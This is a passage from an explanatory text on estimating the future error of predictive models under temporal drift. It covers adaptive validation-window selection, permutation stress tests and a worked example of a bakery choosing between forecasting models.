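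At the longest gaps, such a curve reflects small training sets as well as model age. The portraits cover 104 yearly periods, so only the four earliest cutoffs, which have the least training data, have a test 100 periods later. Models trained on the 1905 portraits alone averaged between 45% and 51% on later years, which is no better than guessing. Where the record is long enough, using the same length of training window at every cutoff would separate the effect of age from that of training set size.

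Averaging over cutoffs also hides how much the curve depends on the starting year. All 21 models trained on portraits up to 1944 did worse on later years, by 8 to 25 percentage points. Of the 21 trained up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978 itself. An analyst who applied the decline measured at the earlier cutoff to the later one would have predicted a drop where most models improved.

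The best model is the one with the lowest error at the gap where the bakery will use it, which is not always the one with the flattest curve. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images declined the least but averaged 62% accuracy on future years, while a large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points and averaged 79%.

For the café model that averages the latest four months, the bakery can test gaps of only up to eight months. The drift component rises from 6.3 at a gap of one month to 90 at eight. If the bakery plans to freeze the model for a year, it has to extrapolate the curve by four months. A straight line fitted to the eight points gives an average of 65 over the year, and a parabola gives the true value of 76. The parabola is right only because orders rise steadily, and with noisy scores it would be hard to tell which curve fits better. Both extrapolations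 assume that the process will change in the coming year as it did in the past one.

Based on how fast the error grew in their simulation, Hornung and colleagues recommend retraining often and repeating the last-block estimate each time, which also makes long extrapolations unnecessary.

### Letting the data choose the look-back window

Averaging recent scores requires choosing how far back to go. A longer window reduces noise but increases the error from drift. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes an algorithm that chooses the window without knowing how fast the process changes. It estimates a trained model's expected loss in the current period, using a batch of validation cases from each period up to the present.

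1. For each look-back window of k periods, compute the average loss m_k over the n_k cases in the window and the standard deviation v_k of those losses.
2. Compute an allowance for random error, where M is the range of possible losses and δ is a small probability of failure:

   ψ(k) = v_k √(2 ln(2/δ) / n_k) + 8M ln(2/δ) / (3(n_k − 1))

3. Estimate the drift within the window by comparing it with every shorter window i. Count only the part of the difference that random error cannot explain:

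   φ(k) = the largest value of |m_k − m_i| − ψ(k) − ψ(i), or 0 if all are negative

4. Choose the window with the smallest φ(k) + ψ(k) and report its average loss.

As the window gets longer, ψ usually shrinks, but φ grows once the window reaches back into a period with a different loss. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best trade-off any window could offer. If the process last changed K periods ago, for example, the algorithm does about as well as someone who knew K. The proof assumes independent cases and bounded losses.

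Those factors can hide a large error when the data set is small and the change is moderate. Suppose a model's average squared error was 100 for nine months and has been 150 for the latest three, and individual squared errors have a standard deviation of 180. Suppose also that the algorithm uses the settings from the paper's experiments, δ = 0.1 and M = 0. With 1,000 orders a month, it picks a window of four months and estimates the current error at 137.5. The window includes one month from before the change because the difference is still within the allowance for random error. With 100 orders a month, the algorithm picks all twelve months and estimates 112.5, which is 25% too low. The latest month alone would give 150 on average, with a standard error of 18.

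To choose between two models, Han and colleagues apply the same steps to the difference between the models' losses on each case. Anything that makes a month harder for both models cancels out of the difference, so the window can stay long even when each model's own loss has changed. In regression without input drift, this gives a much stronger guarantee than estimating each model's loss separately. To choose among many models, the algorithm compares them in pairs and keeps each winner until one is left, which takes one fewer comparison than there are models.

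The paper tests this tournament against fixed validation windows on two real data sets. One task was to estimate the weekly share of deep-learning papers among 118,883 machine-learning preprints, with only five validation papers a week. The other was to predict the logarithm of the price of 211,432 flats sold in Dubai over 192 months. The candidate models differed in the length of their training windows and, for the Dubai data, in the type of model.

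| Validation window | Preprints: excess squared error, in thousandths | Dubai flats: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The advantage of the adaptive window is that it was close to the best on both data sets, though it was the best on neither. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the preprints but four months for the flats. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, but nobody could have known that in advance. In simulations with strong drift and little noise, the adaptive window beat every fixed window.

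The algorithm estimates the loss in the current period, not the next one. The experiments drew validation cases from the same weeks or months as the training cases, so the estimate doesn't account for any delay before the model is used. A bakery that will freeze its model for three months would still have to train on older data and validate on newer data. Han and colleagues also note that the method uses one continuous stretch of recent data, so it cannot skip back to the same season a year earlier.

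*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach, using a similar tournament to choose the type of model and the length of its training window together. In predicting the returns of 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the method had an R² of 0.049, measured against a forecast of zero. This was 14% above the best fixed window and more than double the R² of a benchmark validated only on recent data. Returns are so noisy that a short validation block mostly measures luck, so this is strong evidence against relying on the last block alone to choose models on such data. The margin over the best alternative varied. In the 2001 recession the method's R² was 0.125, compared with 0.117 for the best long window and 0.071 for cross-validation. In the 2008 crisis it was 0.041, only slightly above the best long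 window's 0.039. Huang and Wang worked on both papers, so this is not an independent test.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies a related rule to training data, using the longest window for which no comparison with a shorter window detects a significant shift. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) removes noise from the series with wavelets, which separate slow changes from sudden ones, instead of using an explicit window.

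### Reordering the past as a stress test

All the methods so far use the changes in the order they happened. A model that coped with that order might fail if the same changes had come earlier or faster. Žliobaitė (2011), in *Controlled Permutations for Testing Adaptive Classifiers*, proposed rerunning the test on reordered versions of the record. Complete shuffling would remove the drift, so her three permutations disturb the order only partly, to vary the timing, speed and shape of the changes. One moves whole blocks of consecutive observations, which creates sudden jumps. Another picks observations at random and moves them to the end in their original order, so the sequence of changes happens twice.

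The 2025 survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* still lists the technique as a way to measure a learner's robustness, particularly to sudden drift. Hornung and colleagues say that it has not been widely adopted, and object that nobody can tell whether the artificial drift is realistic for a given application. Time-series cross-validation at least uses changes that occurred.

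Another weakness is that reordering cannot create a level that the record does not contain. In the café orders, the drift component of the yearly mean's last-block score is at most 36.1 whichever month comes last, but its true value in month 13 is 42.3. When the process is moving to a new level, even the worst reordering underestimates the error from drift. Permutations are useful for checking whether one adaptive method beats another under many orders of events, but they do not estimate future error.

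### A worked decision

Suppose the bakery has 1,000 café orders from two years, about 42 a month, and will freeze its model for three months. Orders rise by half a loaf a month and the noise variance is 100, but the bakery does not know this. It is considering two models, the mean of all orders and the mean of the latest twelve months. It wants to estimate each model's average error over the next three months, after refitting on the newest data.

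| Model | Validation scheme | Expected score | Standard error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all orders | Shuffled 10-fold | 112 | 5 | 146 |
| Mean of all orders | Time-series, three-month blocks | 117 | 6 | 146 |
| Mean of all orders | Last three months | 136 | 17 | 146 |
| Mean of all orders | Last three months, three-month buffer | 146 | 17 | 146 |
| Mean of the latest 12 months | Four rolling tests of three months | 114 | 7 | 114 |

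The bakery should use the rolling tests. The first test trains on months 1–12 and tests on months 13–15. Each later test moves both windows forward three months, and the last one tests on months 22–24. Every test has the same training length and horizons as the final model, so the score is unbiased under steady drift. The four test blocks contain 500 orders in total, so the standard error is half that of a single block.

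Next, the bakery compares the two models on the last three months. Their expected scores are 136 and 114, with standard errors of 17 and 14. The difference of 22 has a standard error of only 4, because both models predict the same orders and most of the noise cancels. The bakery can therefore safely choose the twelve-month model. With two candidates and such a clear gap, using the same test orders to choose the model and estimate its score adds almost no optimism.

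The bakery then looks at the four scores in order. Each has a standard error of 14, so only a rise of about 40 from the first to the last would stand out. If the scores rise that much, the bakery should use the latest one and accept the extra noise. Otherwise, it refits the model on months 13–24 and reports an expected squared error of 114, give or take 14, assuming that orders will change over the next three months much as they did in the past year.

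The bakery should also check this assumption as soon as it can. Over the first month of use, about 42 orders, the expected average squared error is 111, with a standard error of 24. If a supermarket opened on the first day and reduced the average order by 12 loaves, the error that month would be about 177. The bakery would probably notice, and could retrain with two months of the frozen period left.
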